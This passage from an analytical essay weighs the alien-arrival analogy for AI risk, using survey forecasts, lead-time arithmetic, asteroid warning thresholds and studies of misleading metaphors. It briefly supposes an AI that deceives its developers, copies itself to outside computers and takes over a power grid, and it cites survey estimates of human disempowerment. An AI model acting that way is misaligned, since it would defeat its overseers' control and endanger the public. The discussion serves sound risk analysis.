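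A more modest reply doesn't depend on such numbers. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to reserve for internal use the models that can speed up AI research. If so, governments and outside scientists couldn't study the most important steps. A safeguard that worked on one system might also fail on a more capable one. Gradual progress gives people a chance to learn that the aliens' arrival would not, but people could easily waste that chance.

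### Is the date in human hands?

The largest difference between AI and the aliens is that the aliens will arrive whatever we do, while people are building AI and could build it more slowly. The natural response to the aliens' message is to prepare, but if we were building the aliens ourselves, we would naturally ask why we didn't stop.

Harris doesn't think we can stop AI progress. He says the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull." He thinks only something like a nuclear war or a global pandemic could make people give up improving their technology for good. This may be true of stopping permanently, but a ten-year delay needs no catastrophe. Harris also has a reason to want a delay, since he stresses that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Slower progress may not prevent such AI from arriving, but it would let people finish more safety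 work first. Russell described the problem to Time as a question of which comes first, general-purpose AI or the knowledge of how to make it safe. We could postpone the arrival of AI as well as work faster on safety, whereas we could only prepare faster for the aliens.

Developers often say that they can't slow down. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog post that quotes the *Wired* interview, Harari says developers tell him they know it would be wiser to go slower, but they can't trust their competitors to do the same. If they are right, whether the analogy holds depends on who "we" are. A company that does a tenth of the world's AI research could stop tomorrow and delay the result only slightly, so for that company the date is almost as fixed as the aliens' landing. But all the companies and governments together could choose to delay AI's arrival.

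On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the companies were exaggerating how much this was a coordination problem and could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

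Forecasters disagree about whether governments will step in soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expect early restrictions treat Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities already exist. Those who expect late restrictions think that such voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than what a company may release.

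Withholding a model also delays AI's arrival less than it seems to. Taylor quotes the remark "Just because you develop it, doesn't mean you have to deploy it." That is true, but keeping a model private postpones its arrival only for customers. The company can still use it to build the next one.

The alien story also leaves out the downside of delay. Nobody loses anything if the aliens are late, but the 2014 article lists the end of war, disease and poverty among the things people might hope for from AI, and each year of delay would postpone whichever of these AI can bring about. People can slow AI development, which they couldn't do with the aliens' arrival, but researchers disagree about whether a slower pace would be better. In ESPAI's 2024 round, they chose the pace of global AI development that would make them most optimistic over the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose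 a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

### The chance of arrival and the chance of harm

Human-level AI might turn out well, as might an alien landing, so predicting its arrival doesn't mean predicting disaster. ESPAI has separate questions about harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the general one, which is about the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2024 round, the median answer was 10%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled answers from 1,489 people to all three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

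The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in a little over a year. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling may again be partly due to people's preference for round numbers.

Other estimates of 10% mean different things. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was greater than 10%. This claim is much more alarming than ESPAI's, which has no deadline and also covers disempowerment. (The summary above the Los Angeles Times article changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which would shorten the period from ten years to about four.) *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also gave a median of 10% when asked ESPAI's question. The models probably learned the figure from published surveys, so their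 agreement adds no evidence.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Attendees at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer in the 40–60% range before it began, though their question was worded slightly differently.

Multiplying these estimates by the chance that AGI arrives by 2050 does not give the chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by then. LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 and ESPAI's median for catastrophe is 10%, but the product, 4%, is not the chance of that catastrophe or of anything else.

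ESPAI's general question isn't conditional on powerful AI arriving, so a researcher who thinks it never will can answer 0%, and that answer is already part of the result. Multiplying the result by the chance of arrival therefore counts the same doubt twice. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, will otherwise never come, and is the only possible cause of the catastrophe. Dividing an overall risk of 10% by 0.8 then gives the risk if AGI does arrive, which is 12.5%.

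The risk may also depend on the date. The table assumes that a single person holds both views, and gives two ways to reach the same 10%:

| | Risk if AGI arrives by 2050 (40% chance) | Risk if it arrives later this century (40% chance) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date makes no difference | 12.5% | 12.5% | 5% + 5% = 10% |
| Early arrival is more dangerous | 20% | 5% | 8% + 2% = 10% |

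AGI that arrives by 2050 contributes 5 percentage points of risk in the top row and 8 in the bottom row. Nobody asked ESPAI's respondents how the risk changes with the date, so we can't tell from its figure which row is closer to the truth. People who use the alien argument should favour the bottom row, because they believe that time to prepare reduces the danger, and in the top row the danger is the same whenever AI arrives.

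The two surveys asked different people about different events. ESPAI's question covers any advance in AI, including systems well short of AGI, which also worried respondents. About 70% thought that dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The alien story leaves out the people who might misuse AI, even though this was the more common of the two concerns.

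Another ESPAI question, reproduced in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, would be easier to combine with a date. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. One could validly multiply those answers by the same respondents' probability that HLMI ever arrives, but the result still wouldn't show when the harm would come.

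### The argument without the aliens

Nothing in the reasoning requires a spaceship. The argument can be put like this:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI will match or exceed human researchers within a few decades.
2. If it does, there is a chance of extreme harm that is too large to ignore.
3. Some work would reduce that chance, and would reduce it more if it began now than if it began later.
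4. The work is worth its cost, including anything lost through delay.
5. So that work should begin now.

This is a better argument than the original. It needs only some chance of arrival and some chance of harm, and the forecasts support both, even if they disagree about how large those chances are. It also makes explicit two premises that the alien story leaves implicit, that starting now is better than starting later and that the work is worth the resources it takes. These premises are the hardest to defend, and the story makes them look easier to defend than they are.

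Without the alien story, the argument is less vivid and its conclusion is weaker, because "that work should begin now" could mean a few research grants or a worldwide halt, depending on what the evidence supports. But the story never justified anything stronger. It seemed forceful because it assumed that the aliens were certain to arrive and, in later versions, that they were hostile. Nobody has established either about AI. The story proved only that a distant arrival is no excuse by itself for inaction, and we don't need the story to show that.

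That point also matters less than it did in 2014. The companies now give dates of 2027 and 2028 for automating their own research, and 72% of ESPAI's 2024 respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Someone who still objects to acting now is more likely to think that AI will be harmless, that the proposed measures won't work, or that they cost too much. The alien story won't persuade that person, because it assumes what they deny.

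## When does a distant and uncertain date justify preparing today?

Whether it is better to prepare now or later depends on how many years the preparation takes as well as on the arrival date, so the alien story can't show that preparing now is better. Russell makes this point in *Human Compatible* with the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth decades from now. The right time to start preparing depends partly on how long it takes to build a defence.

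A distant date could justify waiting if it were certain. Suppose aliens will land in exactly 50 years and preparing for them takes 15. People could do nothing for 35 years and still be ready, although it would be foolish to leave no margin for delays. Nobody knows when AI will match human researchers, so anyone who waits risks being unprepared when it does. That uncertainty is one of the better reasons to start now, though people often give it as a reason to wait.

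### Comparing arrival dates with the lead time

If preparation starts in year s and takes L years, the chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished is F(s + L), where F(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by the end of year t. If we do not assume that AGI will arrive this century, the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts imply that this chance is 20% for work ending in 2039, 40% for 2050, 60% for 2065 and 80% for 2100.

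Assume that preparation takes 15 years. Work that starts in 2026 ends in 2041, which is two of the eleven years from 2039 to 2050. If the probability rises evenly over those years,

F(2041) = 20% + (2/11) × 20% ≈ 24%

Work that starts in 2036 ends in 2051, one year into the fifteen from 2050 to 2065:

F(2051) = 40% + (1/15) × 20% ≈ 41%

The same method gives the chance of being too late for other lead times:

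| Lead time | Start in 2026 | Start in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 24% |
| 10 years | 15% | 33% |
| 15 years | 24% | 41% |
| 20 years | 33% | 48% |
| 30 years | 48% | 61% |
| 50 years | 66% | 72% |

These figures treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast and assume that the probability rises evenly between the experts' dates, starting from zero in 2026. The assumption of an even rise hardly affects the 24% and the 41%, because 2041 and 2051 are close to dates the experts gave. It matters much more for work that would end in the early 2030s, because the experts gave no date before 2039. The 15 years is also an assumption, because nobody knows how long adequate preparation would take.

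If preparation takes 5 to 30 years, delaying it by ten years raises the chance of finishing too late by 13 to 18 percentage points. A 15-year programme that starts now and a 5-year programme that starts in 2036 both have a 24% chance of finishing too late, because both end in 2041. Preparing ten years faster therefore reduces that chance as much as starting ten years sooner.

With a 15-year lead time, the delay matters only if AGI arrives between 2041 and 2051. Both programmes would be too late for an earlier arrival and ready for a later one. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 therefore has no reason to start a 15-year programme and should look for work that produces results within a year or two, while someone who is sure it is a century away can wait. The people with most reason to start a 15-year programme today are those who think AGI could well arrive in the 2040s, even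 though many of them probably regard that date as comfortably distant.

A forecast with a very late median can still imply a substantial early risk. ESPAI's 2023 forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) has a median year of 2116, but it also puts the chance of FAOL at 10% by 2037 and about 20% by 2051. On those figures, a 15-year programme has about a 13% chance of finishing too late if it starts in 2026, and about a 20% chance if it starts in 2036.

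### Harm, effectiveness and cost

Being late matters only if AGI is dangerous and the preparation would have helped. Let h be the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if it arrives and nobody has prepared, and let r be the fraction of that chance that preparation removes. Starting in 2026 instead of 2036 then lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by

h × r × [F(2051) − F(2041)]

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites two survey estimates for h. Experts in one survey gave human-level AI an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the median expert in the other gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The difference in brackets is 17.7 percentage points before rounding. If h is 10% and preparation removes a tenth of the danger, the early start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.18 percentage points, or 1 in 565.

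This is small, but its value depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the damage would be $100 billion, it is worth paying up to about $177 million to start in 2026 instead of 2036. The figure is $88 million if h is 5% and $319 million if h is 18%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, almost any value that people put on avoiding it will justify a research programme, but not necessarily a long halt to AI development, which could mean a large loss of medicines and income.

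The right figure to compare with the $177 million is the extra cost of starting early, since somebody pays for the work either way. That extra cost includes interest on money spent ten years sooner and the cost of any work that turns out to be useless.

The least certain number is r. There are surveys about h, however unreliable, but nobody has measured how much 15 years of preparation would reduce the danger. The value of r could even be negative if, for example, safety research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

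The calculation also assumes that unfinished preparation is worthless, which is too harsh. If the benefit instead grows steadily over the 15 years, so that a programme interrupted halfway gives half the protection, both start dates look better, but the gap between them shrinks by only about one percentage point. The case for starting early therefore doesn't depend much on whether unfinished work helps.

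### The case for waiting

The calculation so far has assumed that a programme designed in 2026 is as good as one designed in 2036, but people in 2036 will probably know much more about what AGI will look like. With a 15-year lead time, the early programme has a 56% chance of being ready before an AGI that arrives this century, and the later one has a 39% chance. Waiting is better if the early programme would be less than about 69% as useful as the later one, which is the ratio of those two chances.

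Early work on a distant danger could easily be less useful than later work, because the details of the danger are hard to see from far away. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

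However, he thought some kinds of work were worth much more if done early. Changing direction is one, because a field working on the wrong problem wastes more effort the longer it continues. Training is another, because people trained early have longer to use what they learn. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, and he suggested that an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of work later. People, money and political influence are also fairly safe from nearsightedness, because a movement can redirect them when it learns more.

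The remaining reason to start early is what Ord calls serial depth. Some research has to be done in sequence, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth. The case for a long lead time depends on this, because if a thousand researchers could do in one year what a hundred do in ten, people could wait and then hire more researchers. Ord was less sure about serial depth than about his other factors, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years. If AI safety research is similar, 15 years is too long an estimate for the research itself. But training the thousand researchers might still take a decade, and Ord would start that sort of work first.

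He therefore advised in 2014 that the next decade go mostly to finding the right direction and building up resources, with more research on specific risks after that. He allowed for some early research, partly to check whether a risk was credible and partly to win academic respect for the subject. That decade is now over. In 2014 he put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. Nearsightedness is a weaker objection when the expected date is 12 years away than when it is 30, and researchers can now study systems that already do part of a researcher's work.

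His own 80% range still runs from 3 years to 100. He doesn't see this as a reason to wait, because he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He compares officials who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt.

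Ord doesn't think that everyone should rush. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plans to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. A person's best project is often several times as valuable as her second best, so a 20% loss usually won't change her choice. He recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field.

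These arguments support delaying some kinds of work, but not postponing all of it without saying until when. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, but that the problem "must eventually be faced". That may be right, but we can't assess "eventually" without an estimate of how long preparation would take. Someone who takes this view should be able to name the year or the observation that would make them start preparing.

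### Agreed thresholds for asteroids

Astronomers have already named theirs. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies plan responses to dangerous asteroids, worked with the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) to agree on thresholds in advance. The purpose, according to SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), was to settle which situations deserve more than routine attention. UN-SPIDER's *Near Earth Objects* and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* describe the rules:

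| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit given |
| SMPAG advises on ways to deflect it | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| Authorities on the ground start planning | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |

The thresholds fit the lead-time argument well. A space mission can take many years to design, launch and reach its target, so SMPAG gets involved up to 50 years ahead, when the chance of impact is as low as 1%. Planning for an impact on the ground takes less time and affects many more people, so it can wait until the chance is higher and the date is closer. UN-SPIDER describes the 1% level as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late.

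Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to meet the criteria for a formal warning. A telescope in Chile first reported it on 27 December 2024, and a month later its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued the warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (IAWN, 2025). It gave a 1.3% chance of impact and a size of 40 to 90 metres, enough to cause blast damage up to 50 km away. *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025) reported that, of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids, 2024 YR4 was the only one with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting Earth.

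The chance rose to 3.1% on 18 February. Three days later it was below 1%, and by 23 February it was 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

Astronomers had expected something like this rise and collapse in the probability. Early observations narrow down where an asteroid will be on the impact date to a long strip of space, with the Earth somewhere inside it. If the strip is 80 Earth-widths long and every point is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further observations usually shorten the strip until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. SMPAG's chairman, Detlef Koschny, gave Scientific American much the same explanation while the probability was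 still rising.

According to the January warning, the chance of impact could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall back below 1%. If such estimates are well calibrated, at most 13% of asteroids with a 1.3% chance of impact can go on to reach a 10% chance, because otherwise more than 1.3% of them would hit.

SMPAG didn't start planning a mission, even though the asteroid met its criteria. Notes from IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), held a few days after SMPAG's own meeting, record that SMPAG thought it was too early and would watch how the probability changed. Waiting was sensible because astronomers knew when they would learn more. They could observe 2024 YR4 until early April 2025 and again from June 2028. Waiting until April would use up about two months of the almost eight years available to prepare, while waiting until June 2028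 would leave only four and a half years.

Nobody can draw up a similar timetable for AI. New models and surveys will appear, but researchers don't expect to find out in any particular month whether AGI is coming in 2035 or 2075.

Suppose we applied the asteroid thresholds to AI anyway, still assuming that AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. LEAP's figures put the chance of AGI at 33% within 20 years and 66% within 50, so the chance of catastrophe would be about 3% within 20 years and 7% within 50. Under the astronomers' rules, that is enough to justify a warning and work on countermeasures, but not yet planning on the ground. The comparison understates the case for preparing insofar as an AI catastrophe could be vastly worse than an impact by 2024 YR4, which later measurements put at about 60 metres across, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports. But it also treats opinions about AI as though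 they were measurements, which makes the case look stronger than it is.

### Why an asteroid's probability is firmer

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, makes the same leap from measurement to opinion. He asks readers to suppose that half of astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance, and compares the public's response with the one in the film *Don't Look Up*, where scientists can't get anybody to act on an approaching comet.

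Astronomers calculate the probability of an asteroid impact, so if half of them said 10% and the rest said much less, people would suspect that somebody had made a mistake. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the orbit, compared their results and all arrived at 0.004%. They used well-tested laws of motion and knew roughly how large the errors in their observations were. They still had to make judgements, such as which observations to leave out, and they all relied on the same pool of data. But the data came from many telescopes, so a fault at one was unlikely to mislead everyone.

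Astronomers can also check each prediction against the next night's observations, and they have tracked thousands of other asteroids. AI researchers have no equation that predicts when AGI would arrive or what it would do, and no earlier arrivals to learn from. Their forecasts may also change the outcome, because people can respond by speeding up or slowing down their work, whereas an asteroid stays on its course unless somebody deflects it. The survey result is also weaker than Tegmark makes it sound, because it describes only the researchers who replied, and the question wasn't only about extinction.

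Still, doubt about a probability estimate isn't by itself a reason to lower it. Suppose a critic thinks the researchers' 10% is so unreliable that the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is still 10%, so anyone who has to decide today should act as if the risk were 10%. To justify a lower number, the critic needs a reason to think the researchers' estimate is too high. The unreliability does justify spending more on finding out the true risk, as astronomers do when they book extra telescope time.

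The bigger problem for Tegmark's comparison is that the scientists in the film have a workable plan to deflect the comet, which politicians ignore, whereas Tegmark admits that researchers trying to make superintelligence safe have so far failed to develop a trustworthy plan. In terms of the earlier calculation, r is large in the film but unknown for AI. His point that these researchers need more time is stronger, because the longer preparation takes, the more harm delay does.

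### Waiting for a fire alarm

People who plan to prepare later need a way to know when to start. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that they will never get a clear signal. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded.

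Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thinks progress in AI will always resemble the smoke, because someone can argue that the task was easier than it looked however impressive the result is, as people did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

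He then argues from history that experts won't raise the alarm either. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had led the study of the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine".

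These three cases are not a fair sample. Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were wrong, and two of them concern the same technology. Rutherford also spoke nine years before Fermi's reactor, so his case doesn't illustrate a breakthrough that seemed decades away when it was within five years. Yudkowsky says this happens "very often", but he doesn't count the technologies that experts called distant and did take decades or never arrived.

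Selecting embarrassing quotations can be very misleading. If experts said "fifty years away" every year for the fifty years before each technology arrived, a historian could find an embarrassing quotation about every technology from the final five years before it arrived. But only five of the fifty statements about each technology would be that late, so someone who heard "fifty years" in a random year would have a 10% chance of seeing the technology within five years. Including technologies that never arrived would make the chance even smaller.

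*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* concedes that people were right to say flight was decades away when it was. Yudkowsky argues that experts felt and said the same thing when it was close, so their statements don't help anyone tell the two situations apart. The flight example supports this argument. But if "fifty years away" is uninformative, it isn't evidence that AGI is close either, and we have to rely on base rates and any other evidence available.

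One reader replied to the essay with an example. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even immediately before the 1 comes up. That forecast is correct, but there is also about a 23% chance of a 1 in the next five rolls (1 − 0.95⁵). Similarly, a person can expect something to take twenty years and still have good reason to prepare for it to happen within five.

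Fermi's case is the most instructive of the three because he apparently gave a number. Being 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible means giving it a 10% chance, which may have been a reasonable forecast. Even if a chain reaction was probably impossible, a 10% chance of an atomic bomb would have been an excellent reason to start work, and it is ten times the level at which astronomers now issue a warning.

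Yudkowsky has a useful test for people who are confident that AGI is far off. He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Anyone who can rule out AGI for thirty years should find that question easy, but the panel was silent at first and then gave only two tentative answers. One was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a program scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result on Winograd schemas reached about 70%, up from between 50 and 60%, which did not refute the forecast but closed much of the gap to 80%.

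He also argues that experts forget how quickly their tools improve. In 2017 he estimated that a graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He uses this to show that AGI could come sooner than it feels, but it also supports Ord's case for waiting, because safety researchers would get better tools too. Which effect matters more depends on whether those researchers would have time to use the better tools.

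The main prediction in Yudkowsky's essay has held up fairly well. Forecasters still disagree by decades, even though companies now claim to have automated much of their research work. He was less accurate in expecting that people would feel foolish calling AGI imminent until very near the end, since the heads of the leading companies now call it imminent in public.

The historical cases at least show that the people closest to the work may not see a breakthrough coming, so it would be unwise to put off preparing until they agree that one is near.

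A threshold agreed in advance could trigger preparation instead. The astronomers' 1% threshold is arbitrary, but it worked as an alarm in January 2025 because the agencies had accepted it beforehand and several centres could calculate the probability. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of its research pace is somewhat similar, but the company set the threshold, held the evidence and judged the result itself, so outsiders have much less reason to treat it as an alarm.

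## How do analogies lead forecasters and their audiences astray?

Comparing AI to an alien message or an approaching asteroid can show that a reason for waiting is a bad one. But people often infer a date, a probability or a remedy from an analogy that doesn't support one. Psychologists have tested how easily analogies sway people, mostly with questions about war and crime, and the effects look smaller in the later, larger studies.

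### Experiments on misleading comparisons

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students what to do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy. All the students read about the same threat, but some read details that recalled the Munich crisis and the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in railway boxcars, while others read details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. How refugees travel has no bearing on whether intervention would work, yet the students who read the Second World War details recommended a more forceful response.

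Expertise may not offer much protection against irrelevant analogies. Gilovich also had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The samples are tiny, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the crisis study on a large scale.

Researchers have repeated an experiment on crime metaphors several times, with mixed results. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. When the students proposed solutions, 74% of the "beast" group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group.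 Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them most, and nearly everyone else named the statistics.

In a follow-up, a single metaphorical word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a similar gap. There was no gap when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. In another version, the metaphor influenced which aspect of crime people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. The metaphor may work by affecting how people interpret what they read next. If so, an alien story would influence an audience more at the start of a talk than at the end.

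Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments with 1,790 people in total and added a neutral version of the report that called crime "a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked for opinions beforehand. People moved towards enforcement after reading the report whichever word it used, so the shift seems to have come from reading about crime at all.

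The dispute then shifted to how to classify neighbourhood watch schemes, one of the five policies on offer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that people had once rated these schemes as closer to enforcement but now rated them as closer to social reform. They combined data from the largest of the four follow-ups with a new experiment of their own. Under the old classification, "virus" readers chose enforcement more often than "beast" readers, the reverse of the original result. Under the new one, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. This is weak evidence because the direction of the result depends on how one policy is classified.

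Their other new experiment is more convincing because it offered 521 people only two policies, street patrols and education reform. In the "beast" group 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the "virus" group. In 2011 the pair had reported that a metaphor could make more difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In this experiment the gap between the metaphor groups was about a third of the gap between the parties, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also found the effect among 115 German speakers, but it was no longer statistically significant once they included people whose answers mixed enforcement and reform equally.

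Across 91 experiments on political messages from 2000 to 2017, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. Changing a few words had almost no effect (0.04). Presenting a whole subject through a comparison, such as an election as a military campaign, had a larger effect (0.22), and the alien argument is closer to this kind of message. A good comparison therefore probably shifts an audience's views only slightly.

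There is less evidence about AI itself. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of the metaphors that members of the public use for AI, people who described it as a friend or a teacher tended to trust it more. But the main metaphors explained only an additional 3% of the variation in trust after accounting for other factors, and people who already trust AI may be more inclined to call it a friend. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) relates perceived risk to how human a system seems and how much people trust it. To test how the alien story affects forecasts, someone would have to tell it to a random half of a group and then ask everyone when they expect AI to match human researchers.

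Vivid detail can mislead people even without a comparison. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable, because it is the first with a condition added. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

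Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Other researchers have reproduced it many times, but how often people make it depends on how the question is put. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's own tests, the share of people making the mistake fell from 65% to 25% when they had to say how many people out of 100 fitted each description. In forecasts about AI, a detailed story in which a model deceives its developers, copies itself to another company's computers and then takes over a power grid may sound more likely than the general claim that AI might get out of control, even though each added step makes the story less likely.

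### Five mistakes and their repairs

Most of the trouble that comparisons cause in arguments about AI comes from errors that a careful listener can catch, and it doesn't need a psychological explanation.

The simplest mistake is to treat an imagined case as a data point. Suppose a woman who gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2040 hears the story about an alien message and goes up to 30%. Anyone can invent such a story whether or not human-level AI is coming by 2040, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she should stay at 20%. Only things that have happened should change her estimate, though the story may still change her mind about what to do given a 20% chance.

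People also pick the comparison after they have reached the conclusion. Someone who thinks AI is near mentions powered flight, while someone who thinks it is distant mentions fusion power, and the audience learns only what each of them already believed. It helps to write down which features matter before looking for a case, and then to look for another case with the same features and a different outcome. Three experiments in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) offer some support for that last step. People who explain how one outcome could come about tend to become too confident in it, and the experiments suggest that imagining any plausible alternative reduces this bias, even if the alternative isn't the exact opposite.

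Double counting is harder to spot. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers how long it might take to get from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He says personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs and AI has so far spread faster, so he gives an even chance that it will take less than 10 years. His estimate came largely from the history of the computer, so a reader who cites both that history and Alexander is mostly counting the same evidence twice. If the computer comparison should triple the odds of a fast spread, a reader who started at 20% should end up at 43%. If she triples the odds again because Alexander agrees, she reaches 69%. To avoid this, she would need to know what he would have estimated without the comparison.

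Alexander's dates also show how people can mistake a median year for an arrival date. He gives a 25% chance of AI that could do those jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Reporting this as "AGI in 2034" leaves out the uncertainty, because his figures imply a 50% chance that it comes either by the end of 2027 or after 2045. A speaker who puts a median year into the aliens' message gives it a certainty that the forecaster never claimed. Quoting all three years avoids this.

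Probably the most serious mistake is to infer that a particular measure will work because the problem is urgent. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Whether six months would help depends on what researchers could do in that time that they couldn't do otherwise, and on whether every company would stop. Someone convinced by the alien analogy that humanity should prepare may think it also justifies the pause, but it addresses neither question. In the crime experiments, the word "beast" seems to have led some people to favour more police, although the report they read contained no evidence that more police would reduce crime. Anyone who proposes a measure should be able to explain how it would reduce the danger and what they would expect to see if it were failing.

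### Comparisons that reassure

Sceptics make the same mistakes. The remark about Mars that Harris attacked is best known from Andrew Ng. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

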